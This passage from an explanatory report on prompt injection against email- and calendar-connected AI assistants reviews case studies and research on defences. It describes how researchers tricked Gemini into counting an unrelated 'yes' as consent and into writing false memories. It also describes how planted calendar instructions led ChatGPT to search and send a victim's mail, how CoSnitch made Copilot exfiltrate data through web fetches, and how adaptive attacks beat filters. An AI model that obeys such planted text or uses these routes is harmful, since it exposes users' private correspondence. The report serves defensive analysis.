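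To make Gemini use its tools, the researcher first tried the earlier study's technique of planting an instruction that waits for a later remark, but Gemini now refused every time. The researcher inferred from trial and error that Google had added a check on whether the user's last reply made sense as an answer to Gemini's last output. The researcher then made that output include a request for permission that the user was unlikely to notice. When the user said "yes" to something else, the software counted it as consent. The researcher used this method to open windows and start a video stream, as in the earlier study.

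The method also let the researchers write to Gemini's long-term memory, which they hadn't managed before. Gemini saved a false name for the user and, in a separate demonstration, set up a daily task to read the user's recent messages. Since the memory applies across the whole account, a message to someone's phone could affect what Gemini tells them on their laptop.

SafeBreach reported all this in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved classifier had stopped it. SafeBreach published the work in June 2026. It sells security testing, so it has a reason to make the results sound dramatic, and it gives no success rates for the attacks that worked. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* adds that the researchers found no evidence of anyone using the flaw against real victims. Even so, the study casts some doubt on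 the earlier reassessment's assumption that an attacker would need special equipment and months of preparation. Trial and error was enough here, though the comparison is loose because Google's defences weren't the same five.

### When the author is hard to identify

The assumption can fail even if it is narrowed so that an assistant ignores instructions from strangers. Text from colleagues, from the user and from the assistant's own records can also be unsafe to trust.

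An attacker who takes over a colleague's account sends mail from the right address, through the right servers, with a valid signature, so the calendar treats the attacker as a known sender. Accounts do need better protection, but the assistant was already giving colleagues too much authority before the takeover. Even the real colleague had no right to tell the user's assistant to search the user's mail. If the assistant gave colleagues only the authority they actually have, such as proposing a meeting, the attacker would gain little more than that.

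An email from a colleague's account can contain a stranger's text even if nobody has stolen the account. Suppose a colleague receives the workshop organiser's three paragraphs and forwards them with the comment "Worth going?" The colleague wrote only those two words, but the whole message comes from the colleague's account, and if the company uses DKIM, its signature covers the quoted paragraphs too. A system that records one sender for each email will attribute the stranger's text to the colleague. Using quotation marks and "On Tuesday, so-and-so wrote" lines to identify the original writer helps only a little, because they are ordinary text that anyone can edit or invent.

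The problem is worse when the user copies the text themselves. Someone who pastes the organiser's paragraphs into a private note to read later creates a document that they own, that only they can read and that lists them as the author. Those details are accurate, but the organiser still wrote the paragraphs, and the user didn't paste them because they wanted them obeyed. To handle this properly, software would have to track the origin of each passage, but copying plain text between programs usually discards that information.

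An assistant's own memory is the hardest of these cases because the original words may be gone as well. For example, a hostile email might claim that a supplier's bank details have changed. On Monday, the assistant summarises the email and saves "The supplier's new account number ends in 4471" to memory. The user deletes the email on Tuesday. When the user asks for help with an invoice on Thursday, the saved line enters the context as an established fact. It contains no command for a filter to find and doesn't show that a stranger supplied the number. SafeBreach's false name was a harmless version of the same problem.

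Even when an assistant works as intended, its summaries can lose track of who said what. Summarising ten emails in one paragraph means leaving out details, and the source of a claim is often among the first to be dropped. Software could attach a warning to anything derived, directly or indirectly, from outside text. But if an assistant read the user's mail every morning, nearly every line of its memory would soon carry the warning, which would then give the user very little information.

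Nassi and colleagues propose a stricter rule: the assistant can't update its memory after using a tool that brings in outside data. This rule would have prevented the invented bank fraud. It would also prevent the assistant from remembering a new dentist's address from the practice's email, unless the user typed it in.

### The cost of distrust

That lost address points to a reasonable objection to everything above. Most of what people receive is harmless. If someone gets 50 emails a day and one email a year is an attack, more than 99.99% of their mail is safe. People connect an assistant to their email so that it can use what others have written, and an assistant that distrusted all of it would be useless.

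The calendar setting shows that even mild distrust inconveniences users. Calendly tells its customers how to switch back to "From everyone", because otherwise a booking from a new client may not appear until someone confirms it. Grossi expects Brown's change to most affect staff who manage other people's calendars or often meet people from outside, and lets individuals reverse it. Users who switch back would be giving up some protection for a good reason. Nassi and colleagues, who have strong reasons for caution, also prefer making a function safe to removing it.

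The reply is right about the drawbacks, but its premise that most mail is harmless is less reassuring than it seems. The share of harmless messages describes what arrives by chance, whereas the attacker behind the one bad email in 18,000 wrote it deliberately, having thought about what the assistant would do with it.

Distrust also doesn't have to be all or nothing, contrary to the reply. An assistant can use a text as information without following instructions in it. If the user says, "Put the flight from this email in my calendar", the email can supply the time and the airport because the user has already chosen the action. A dishonest email could still supply a false time, and the user might miss a plane, but it couldn't make the assistant search the user's mailbox as well.

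Enforcing that distinction requires knowing which words came from outside, so some proposed defences attach provenance labels to data. Forwarded threads and saved summaries cause trouble for these defences because they make it harder to tell where the words came from. The distinction also works best when the user asks for something specific. Someone who tells an assistant to "deal with whatever came in today" wants it to take its tasks from the emails, and leaves the assistant to decide which senders can set them.

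## Why input validation does not carry over

To use outside text as information without obeying it, an assistant must keep commands and data apart. Programmers had this problem long before language models, because websites pass text from strangers to databases that execute commands. They usually handle it with input validation and a few related techniques, which work well enough that many people expect them to protect assistants too.

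### How ordinary software handles hostile text

Validation means checking that input is what the program expects. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, separates checks on format from checks on content. A booking site might check that the guest count is a number (format) and that it is between one and ten (content). MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists size, price and type among the properties a program may need to check. MDN recommends listing the values a program allows, because a list of forbidden values lets through anything its author didn't think of.

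Names are harder to check because a name field has to accept almost anything. "O'Brien" contains an apostrophe, and in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, apostrophes mark where a piece of text begins and ends. A program can "escape" the apostrophe by adding a character that makes the database treat it as ordinary text. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that gives security advice, strongly discourages relying on this. Escaping rules vary between databases, and OWASP can't guarantee that escaping stops every attack.

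OWASP prefers the parameterised query. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a command. A visitor who types "tom" produces this:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

An attacker types `tom' OR '1'='1` instead, and the command becomes:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first apostrophe ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the database returns every customer's balance.

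With a parameterised query, the developer writes the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

This fixes the command's table, column and comparison before the data arrives, so the visitor's text can only supply the value to compare. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The program doesn't have to recognise the attack, and Mr O'Brien can still check his balance.

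GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) also notes that some parts of a query can't be placeholders. For table names, which are one example, OWASP recommends choosing from a fixed list. It recommends validation as a second defence everywhere, but warns that validated data is not necessarily safe to paste into a query.

### No fixed command

An assistant works in the opposite order. The application puts the user's request and the stranger's invitation into the context, and the model produces a tool call only after reading both. The data helps determine what the command will be, so it can't be confined to a gap in a finished command.

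David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models have no inherent distinction between instructions and data. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. In his example, a recruitment system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to ignore commands inside it, but they are adding a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

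David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Two years earlier, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had said prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". He now considers the comparison dangerous, because a developer who knows SQL injection may apply a fix that looks equivalent and assume the problem is solved. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they have to assume that some confusion will remain and limit the damage.

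Validation still helps with the parts of a tool call that have a fixed format. Software can reject an event dated 31 February, for example. But an event's description is free text, so a summary of someone's private meetings would pass validation.

David C's argument describes current models and doesn't rule out building one with a firmer boundary. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building provenance into the model's architecture. The application already has a record of whether each passage came from the maker's instructions, the user, the assistant's earlier output or an outside document, so the model shouldn't have to infer the source from the wording. The approach requires changing and retraining the model, which a company that rents access to someone else's model usually can't do. It also depends on the application's labels, which are misleading when a user pastes a stranger's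 paragraphs into a private note.

### The same words from two people

The sentence "summarise Saturday's meetings in a new event" is a reasonable request when it comes from the user, but when a stranger puts it in an invitation, it is a step towards stealing the details of those meetings. However sophisticated it is, a filter that checks only the sentence must treat both cases the same way, because the text doesn't show who wrote it. The filter therefore either lets the attack through or refuses the user's request.

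Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of a request to delete a file, which might be a clean-up or sabotage. They say that to tell which, a system has to check whether the user authorised the goal, whether the action serves it, whether the instruction came from an authorised source, and whether the data stays within its permitted boundaries. A system can't check any of these from the wording alone. Siu and colleagues define idealised components that could make these checks, including one that identifies which text caused an action, but they don't claim that anyone can build perfect versions.

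Having the filter ignore the user's messages and examine only text from outside helps, but a request's origin, like its wording, doesn't determine whether the assistant should act on it. Dana's email asking for slides came from outside, yet the user wanted the assistant to act on it. *ContextLure* (2026) draws a similar distinction: provenance can establish where information came from, but permission to act has to come from a separate policy on actions.

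Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how much a detector can learn from an email alone. They created 4,200 pairs of work emails that were identical except for one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made an ordinary request. Two of Meta's detectors tried to pick out the emails that claimed authority, and scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

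The low scores are unsurprising, since the emails avoided the crude wording that such detectors are trained to detect. More importantly, the detectors were not given the user's request, and the right action depended entirely on it. The assistant should have replied to both versions if the user had asked it to reply, and to neither if the user had asked only for a summary.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An assistant that can't check such claims must either accept false ones along with genuine ones or reject both. It could check by looking up the approval in the company's records or asking the user, but it would then be relying on evidence from outside the email.

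### Syntax and semantics

According to Miggo, conventional security mostly looks for suspicious strings, such as fragments of SQL or script tags on a web page. The text in the invitation Miggo used to attack Gemini had no such strings and could have been a user's own request. It became harmful because of its meaning in context and because Gemini could create events. The attack worked even though Google was already running a separate model to detect malicious prompts. ReLeak, another attack for extracting private data, succeeded with business-like wording where a direct order had failed.

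Miggo is right that a search for dangerous strings would miss its invitation, but it overstates the difference from conventional attacks, which also depend on context. The attacker's text in the bank example is harmless on a forum where programmers discuss SQL. MDN warns that generic validation can't be the main defence against injection, because it is extremely hard to protect a program without knowing how it will use the input. Some conventional attacks contain no odd strings. OWASP describes attackers who swap one valid value for another that they have no right to use. An attacker might, for example, replace their own account number with a neighbour's.

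Miggo also compares prompt injection with the weaker tools of conventional security. A parameterised query, which is stronger, makes the content of an input irrelevant to the command, so it doesn't need to search for suspicious strings. The bank's developer decides in advance that the input is a name, and the database treats it only as a name. An assistant's developer can't decide in advance how the model will use every invitation, because people want an assistant that can work this out from an ordinary request.

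### Detectors and trained resistance

Without a fixed boundary, developers try to make attacks less likely to succeed. Many use a detector, separate software that examines text entering or leaving the model. A typical detector is a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each text, and the application blocks anything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more ordinary mail.

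Developers can also ask a larger model, known as an "LLM judge", to look for injections. TaskTracker, a research tool, checks for signs that outside text has changed a model's task by comparing the model's internal activity before and after it reads the text. Spotlighting marks outside text with special characters and instructs the model not to follow commands there, but it doesn't detect injections.

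Trained resistance changes the model itself. Developers train the model to continue with the user's task, using examples in which outside text contains a planted command. Meta SecAlign, for example, is a version of Llama 3.3 trained this way.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that the training can have side effects. When the user had asked only for a summary, the ordinary Llama model still sent a reply about half the time, and SecAlign did so 85% to 88% of the time. In another test, the researchers asked both models to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the planted commands, but SecAlign flagged only 55% of them, compared with 90% for the ordinary model. The training may have taught SecAlign to ignore familiar attack patterns without teaching it to consider what the user had authorised. These results cover one trained model, so other training methods may not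 have the same effects.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest, organised largely by Microsoft researchers, that tested several of these defences on a simulated email assistant. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, each an email designed to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address while a simulated user asked for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent mail. At the most complex of the four levels, the email also had to make the assistant include a profit forecast from another email.

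Participants knew which defence they faced and could try as often as they liked. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, but they learned which steps of each attempt had worked. In the first phase, about 3,000 of 370,724 attempts (less than 1%) succeeded completely. Detectors flagged another 21,400 that had got the model to produce exactly the right email, so they stopped about seven in eight of the attacks that had worked on the model.

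Text that avoided detection also tended to be less effective. The model tried to send an email in 19% of flagged attempts and 4% of unflagged ones. Part of that difference probably comes from participants who sent harmless messages to test the detectors.

Counting teams instead of attempts makes the defences look weaker. In the table, the team figures come from the most complex level with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The averages cover all four levels and include only teams that eventually succeeded. The false alarms come from a later check on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

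| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not given | Not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4.0% or 5.7%, depending on the model |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All combined | 17% | Not given | 10.0% |

When the organisers later reran the LLM judge on 25,323 attacks that had triggered the email tool, it caught 99.4% of them. Yet almost a third of the teams had beaten it at the most complex level. These results are compatible because a team needed only one successful attack, even after hundreds of failures.

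The judge's 5% false alarm rate is also a problem, because someone who receives 50 emails a day would get two or three false alarms daily. If one email a year were an attack, the user would see more than 900 false alarms that year and would probably stop reading the alarms. Microsoft's classifier raised no false alarms on the Enron emails, but it caught only about 60% of the attacks.

The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. That is encouraging, though the phase lasted only five weeks and used two of the four levels. They also changed several defences at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

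Attacks written for the contest also worked on models that were not part of it. SecAlign had let through fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier tests, but it let through 32% of these.

### Attackers who adapt

The gap between SecAlign's two results suggests that the earlier tests were too easy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks not designed to beat their particular defence.

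Nasr and colleagues let the attacks change in response to the defence. Each attack followed a loop: propose some text, score how close it came to working, keep the best attempts and revise them. They ran this loop in four ways:

- calculating which small changes to the text would help, using the model's internal mathematics;
- training an attacking model by rewarding it for progress;
- having a language model rewrite the most promising attempts;
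- holding a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attack methods chosen to suit each one. For most of the defences, at least one method succeeded more than 90% of the time. SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for attackers, but a search that adapted its attacks to the defence reached 96%. Against spotlighting, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

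The researchers also tested four detectors with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search beat three of them at least 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office messages. Some presented the attacker's action as a step that company policy required before the user's task could proceed. A detector strict enough to catch all such messages would also flag a good deal of real office mail.

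People did better than the automated search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries at each. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run.

The researchers deliberately gave attackers generous conditions. For example, the search had access to a detector's confidence score, while a stranger who sends someone an invitation usually gets no feedback. But an attacker can practise on their own account before contacting a victim, and SafeBreach's researcher got past Gemini's defences by trial and error. The models also date from 2025, and some newer ones have resisted attacks much better, as in the 720 failed attempts against Claude. The most durable lesson is that a defence can block every attack in an old test set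 and still fail against someone who has studied how it works.

### What a 1% miss rate means

A filter that catches 99% of attacks sounds reliable, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The chance that at least one of the 100 attempts gets past the filter is therefore about 63%. To steal data, the attacker also needs the model to follow the text. If it did so one time in ten, each attempt would have a 0.1% chance of stealing data, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall to about 10%.

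Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If an attacker sends the same message 100 times to a filter that always gives it the same verdict, the overall chance of success stays at 1%. Similar messages also tend to fail together, so the true chance may be well below 63%. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, although independent attempts would have kept adding successes.

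An attacker who learns from failure can do better than 63%. Suppose the chance of getting through is 1% for each of the first 50 attempts and 5% for each of the next 50, because the attacker has worked out what the filter looks for. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − (0.99⁵⁰ × 0.95⁵⁰), or about 95%. The attacker can also reuse an invitation that gets past a filter protecting millions of accounts, and it will probably get through to many other users until the company notices.

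### What filters can still do

Filter developers can fairly reply that no security measure is perfect and that attackers have limited time and money. In the Microsoft contest, successful teams needed an average of 506 attempts to beat the LLM judge and 89 to beat the text classifier. Someone sending random scam invitations might give up long before making that many attempts. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are a useful part of a wider defence because they are fairly easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated attacks.

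David C recommends recording failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack before it works, and the failed attempts can expose them. He supports techniques that make injection harder, but warns against products that claim to stop it. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording a command.

The reply is strongest when a missed attack would do little harm. An assistant that occasionally gives a wrong answer about Saturday may be acceptable, but one successful attack on an assistant that can read and send all of a user's email could expose years of correspondence. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

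A filter also leaves the assistant's authority unchanged, so an attack that gets through can use all of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that filtering without limiting authority treats the symptom. But it adds that limiting authority addresses only part of the cause if the system ignores how untrusted text influences the assistant's use of its remaining authority.

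## Why access control does not stop it

Access control is the usual way to limit what people and programs can do with someone's data. It checks whether a given identity may perform a given action on a given object. When a colleague opens the user's calendar, for example, the identity is the colleague's account, the action is reading, and the object might be Saturday's two o'clock meeting.

Access control doesn't check on whose behalf an identity is acting, or for what purpose. This hardly matters when people use their own accounts directly, because the account holder is normally the person who wants the action. An assistant also acts under the user's identity, but the instruction to search the mailbox may have come from a stranger's calendar invitation.

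### What a token tells the mail service

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes how OAuth gives an application limited access to a service on behalf of a "resource owner", here the user. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft of the next version, describes the token as a credential that represents attributes such as scope and lifetime.

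A mail service can therefore check whose account a token covers, what the token allows and whether it has expired. The user approved these terms when setting up the connector, perhaps months before asking about Saturday. Suppose the assistant now searches the mailbox for "invoice", either because the user asked or because a planted instruction did:

| | Genuine request | Hijacked request |
|---|---|---|
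| Who wants the search | The user | A stranger |
| Account | The user's | The user's |
| Application using the token | The assistant | The assistant |
| Permission | Read mail | Read mail |
| Search term | "invoice" | "invoice" |
| Gmail's decision | Allow | Allow |

Only the first row differs, and Gmail doesn't receive that information. It can detect that the request came from the assistant rather than the user's browser, but not which text in the assistant's context led to it. The search term is a poor clue, because a search for "password" looks suspicious but may come from a user who forgot theirs.

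If the model mistook a stranger's instructions for the user's, any note it attached to a request to explain the request's purpose would repeat the mistake. Google describes one of its Gmail scopes as "Send email on your behalf". Gmail can check that a token includes this scope, but it has to rely on the assistant to act on the user's behalf.

### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

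Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into code a machine can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler would put debugging notes. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used and kept these statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The directory also contained the company's billing records.

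One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file. It was, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers several checks the compiler might have made and finds a problem with each. It couldn't refuse all files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. It couldn't refuse the system directory either, because some people had legitimate access to it. Refusing the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the notes was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

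According to Hardy, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It needed its own licence to write the statistics, but it should have used the customer's authority to write the notes. The attempt to write them to the billing file would then have failed, because the customer had no right to change that file.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, which identifies a particular file and grants permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of the file's name. A customer who had no capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler.

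Each part of the story has a counterpart in a connected assistant.

| Hardy's story | A connected assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The assistant |
| The customer who named the billing file | The outsider who sent the invitation |
| The name of the billing file | The instructions in the invitation |
| The licence to write in the system directory | The OAuth token |
| The operating system | Gmail or Google Calendar |
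| The billing records | The user's private mail and meetings |

The analogy fails at the second row. Tymshare's customer was entitled to run the compiler and tell it where to put the notes. The compiler correctly treated the orders as the customer's, and its only mistake was to use its own authority on a file name the customer had supplied. The outsider has no right to give the assistant orders, so the assistant makes an extra mistake when it treats the outsider's words as the user's, before it misuses any authority.

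Hardy's solution therefore works less well for assistants. Suppose an assistant had to state whose authority it was using for every tool call. A call made on the stranger's authority would fail, since the stranger has no right to the user's mail. But if the model treated the stranger's text as the user's request, it would name the user, and the call would succeed. Capabilities can still help if software outside the model issues them. A model that receives only a capability for Saturday's events can't open the mailbox, even if it treats the invitation's text as the user's request.

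### An invitation and several approvals

Eito Miyamura's September 2025 demonstration with ChatGPT involved both of the assistant's mistakes. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* reports that his invitation contained instructions for ChatGPT to search the victim's inbox for sensitive information and send it to an address the attacker chose. ChatGPT followed them when the victim asked it to check the calendar and help prepare for the day.

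Miyamura said that an attacker needed only the victim's email address. That is roughly true of what the attacker had to know, but the attack also depended on the victim's settings and actions. The victim had to:

- connect Gmail and Google Calendar to ChatGPT;
- turn on ChatGPT's developer mode;
- have a calendar that showed the invitation, though the victim didn't need to accept it;
- ask ChatGPT about the calendar;
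- approve ChatGPT's actions.

News reports differ on whether the attack required developer mode, which lets ChatGPT users connect outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Tom's Hardware focuses on ChatGPT's built-in Google connectors, which ChatGPT can use automatically once a user has authorised them. SecurityWeek reports that the feature Miyamura exploited was available only in developer mode. SecurityWeek's version seems more likely, because Miyamura's post linked the attack to the MCP support that OpenAI had added that week.

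Developer mode was then a test feature for paying subscribers, and The Decoder reported that ChatGPT asked for separate confirmation before any action that changed something. A September 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* still describes this as the default. Users can inspect the full details of each tool call. They can also have ChatGPT remember their approval of a tool for the rest of a conversation, so someone who approves a harmless email this way might not get a chance to stop a harmful one later.

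Asking the user for approval could stop an attack that access control allows, because the user knows whether they wanted an email sent. But if the request shows only that ChatGPT will use Gmail, the user will probably approve it, because they connected Gmail for that purpose. They are more likely to notice the attack if they look at the email's recipient and text. Miyamura expects "decision fatigue" to make people approve one request after another without checking.

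His demonstration shows that the attack could work on a victim who approved everything. It doesn't show how often ChatGPT would follow such an invitation or how many users would approve the email. Miyamura's company, EdisonWatch, monitors companies' use of AI tools, so it benefits from interest in the problem. The company didn't report the findings to OpenAI, saying this was a known weakness that other assistants share.

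### A request the user never typed

Both the invitation and the access check mattered in Miyamura's attack, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Personal that could steal email without a poisoned email or invitation.

The attack began with a link to Copilot's real website. A link can carry text for a site to put in its input box, but the user normally still has to press Enter to submit it. Varonis, a data-security company, found that an undocumented addition to the link made Copilot run the text as soon as the page loaded. If a signed-in user clicked the link, Copilot processed the attacker's request as if the user had typed it, and kept going even if the user closed the tab immediately.

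The request could make Copilot search any account the user had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. The attacker could then have Copilot put stolen data into a web address and fetch that address, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

Varonis says this was "not a flaw in Gmail or OAuth". The user had authorised Copilot to read the mail. Copilot's design relied on the user starting every request to a connected account, but the link started one instead.

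CoSnitch shows that the authorisation problem is separate from the problem of hostile content. The attack could have worked even if every message in the mailbox was harmless, so a perfect filter for incoming mail would not have stopped it. A model that could perfectly distinguish the user's words from everyone else's would not have stopped it either, because Copilot's website had presented the attacker's words as the user's. Gmail received a valid token and a permitted request, just as it would have if the user had pressed Enter.

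CoSnitch could fairly be described as mostly an ordinary website bug. It resembles cross-site request forgery, a long-standing problem in which a link or page makes someone's browser send a request they didn't choose to a site where they are signed in. Sites usually prevent this by checking that a request came from one of their own pages. A similar check could have stopped Copilot from running the text until the user submitted it. The check would have had to be in Copilot, because Gmail received no evidence of who started the request.

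Varonis also found a separate flaw, an indirect prompt injection that the link didn't depend on. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, hidden instructions in the page could change Copilot's long-term memory.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch against real victims. The United Nations University (UNU) gives its official identifier as CVE-2026-24301 and its severity score as 8.8 out of 10. Varonis warns about theft from businesses, but UNU points out that Copilot Personal is a consumer product. The danger to a business would depend partly on whether its staff had connected work accounts to Copilot Personal.

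### When the access rule itself fails

A similar-looking Copilot problem in early 2026 had a different cause. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, summarised emails labelled confidential even though administrators had configured it not to.

Administrators can create a data loss prevention policy that keeps Copilot from processing emails and files with certain labels. According to Microsoft, a blocked item may still appear among the sources listed under an answer, but Copilot doesn't open it or use its content. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a code error let Copilot Chat use labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, though other folders seemed unaffected.

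Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft's 3 February advisory blamed the code error, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. Office365ITPros tested the policy after the fix arrived, using a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot found the email but did not disclose its content.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft's defence that the bug gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". That is a reasonable point about people's access, because the user had written the emails. But it doesn't address the organisation's separate rule about what Copilot could process, which Microsoft's software didn't enforce for those two folders.

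The bug therefore falls outside the AI integration gap. Nobody had to trick the assistant or combine two services. Microsoft could fix the problem by making the existing rule work as intended, whereas Gmail's access rule was already doing so in the CoSnitch attack.

### Rules about where data may go

Access control determines whether an assistant may read an email, but not what may happen to the contents afterwards. Information-flow control adds rules about where data may go after a program has read it.

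A minimal version needs only two labels, private and public. Suppose the user's dentist appointment is private and the date of a street fair is public. Any text the assistant produces from public data alone is public, but if it also uses private data, the result is private. Destinations have labels too. The user's own notes are private, while an email to someone else, a web request or an event that colleagues can read counts as public. The software then applies one rule:

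| | Private destination | Public destination |
|---|---|---|
| **Private data** | Allow | Block |
| **Public data** | Allow | Allow |

The assistant may post the date of the fair anywhere. A summary of the whole of Saturday includes the dentist appointment, so it can go only into the user's notes.

This rule would have stopped Miyamura's attack from sending private emails to an outside address and CoSnitch from leaking private data through a web request. The software would have needed only correct labels and control over every route out, including web requests. It would not have had to detect the attack or identify who gave the order.

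The rule would also stop the assistant from emailing Saturday's plans to a friend when the user wants it to, so it needs exceptions, and someone other than the model has to make them. If the user makes them, the software has to ask, which brings back the risk of decision fatigue, though it can ask only when private data is about to leave instead of before every action.

A system with only two labels also treats the friend and the attacker alike, because both count as public. A more useful system would record who may read each piece of data, as the rule about readers in the Gemini calendar case did. Several research systems use these more detailed labels.

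An assistant can also reveal private data without copying any of it. Suppose it checks the user's private meetings and then declines a stranger's invitation for Saturday at two. The reply may contain nothing from the calendar, but the stranger can guess that the user is busy. To prevent this, the software would have to treat the decision to decline as private too. But an assistant usually has to check the calendar before answering an invitation, so applying this rule strictly would mean needing the user's permission to answer most invitations.

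The two labels don't stop an instruction to delete Saturday's events, because deleting them doesn't send data anywhere. To stop it, a system needs a second pair of labels, trusted and untrusted, and a rule against using untrusted text to choose which events to delete.

### Would narrower permissions be enough?

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. It is a good principle and much easier to apply than information-flow control. Applying it may seem to make this labelling unnecessary, since an assistant that can't send email, for example, can't email the user's secrets to anyone.

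Google's Gmail scopes can limit some of what an application does, because reading and sending are separate permissions. Google advises developers to request full access only if their application must delete messages immediately and permanently. But one scope covers both managing drafts and sending email, so an application that requests it just to write drafts can also send them.

Narrower permissions can greatly reduce the damage. Someone who has received 50 emails a day for ten years has about 182,500 of them. If an assistant could read only the last week's mail, an attacker could reach 350, or about 0.2% of the total. But those 350 could include a password reset link that arrived that morning, which may be worth more to a thief than all the other messages.

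CoSnitch also shows that withholding permission to send email isn't always enough. The attack used Copilot's ability to fetch web pages to send out the stolen data, so the only Gmail permission it needed was read access. Varonis recommends connecting fewer accounts, which reduces what an attacker can steal but doesn't stop data from leaving this way.

Some tasks need permission both to read and to send. If a user says, "Email Ariel the time from the venue's message," the assistant must read one message and send another. If its permissions cover the whole mailbox and any recipient, an instruction planted in the venue's message could redirect it to read other messages or email someone else, even though the task needs both permissions.

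Permissions that last for one task and name particular messages and people would be safer. The assistant could then read only the venue's message and write only to Ariel, so an outsider would receive nothing. Software would have to set these limits from the user's request before the model reads the message, because the message could otherwise influence them. That is possible when the user names Ariel and the venue, but not when the user asks the assistant to handle the whole day's mail.

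Even permissions that fit the task exactly can allow a leak when the attacker is the person the user wants to answer. Suppose the workshop's organiser asks when the user is free next week, and the user tells the assistant to reply. The assistant needs permission to read next week's calendar and to write to the organiser. If the organiser's email also contains an instruction to include the title of every meeting, the assistant can obey it without exceeding either permission. Preventing that leak requires a rule about the data itself that lets the assistant send the organiser the free times but not the titles.

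## How private data gets out through trusted components

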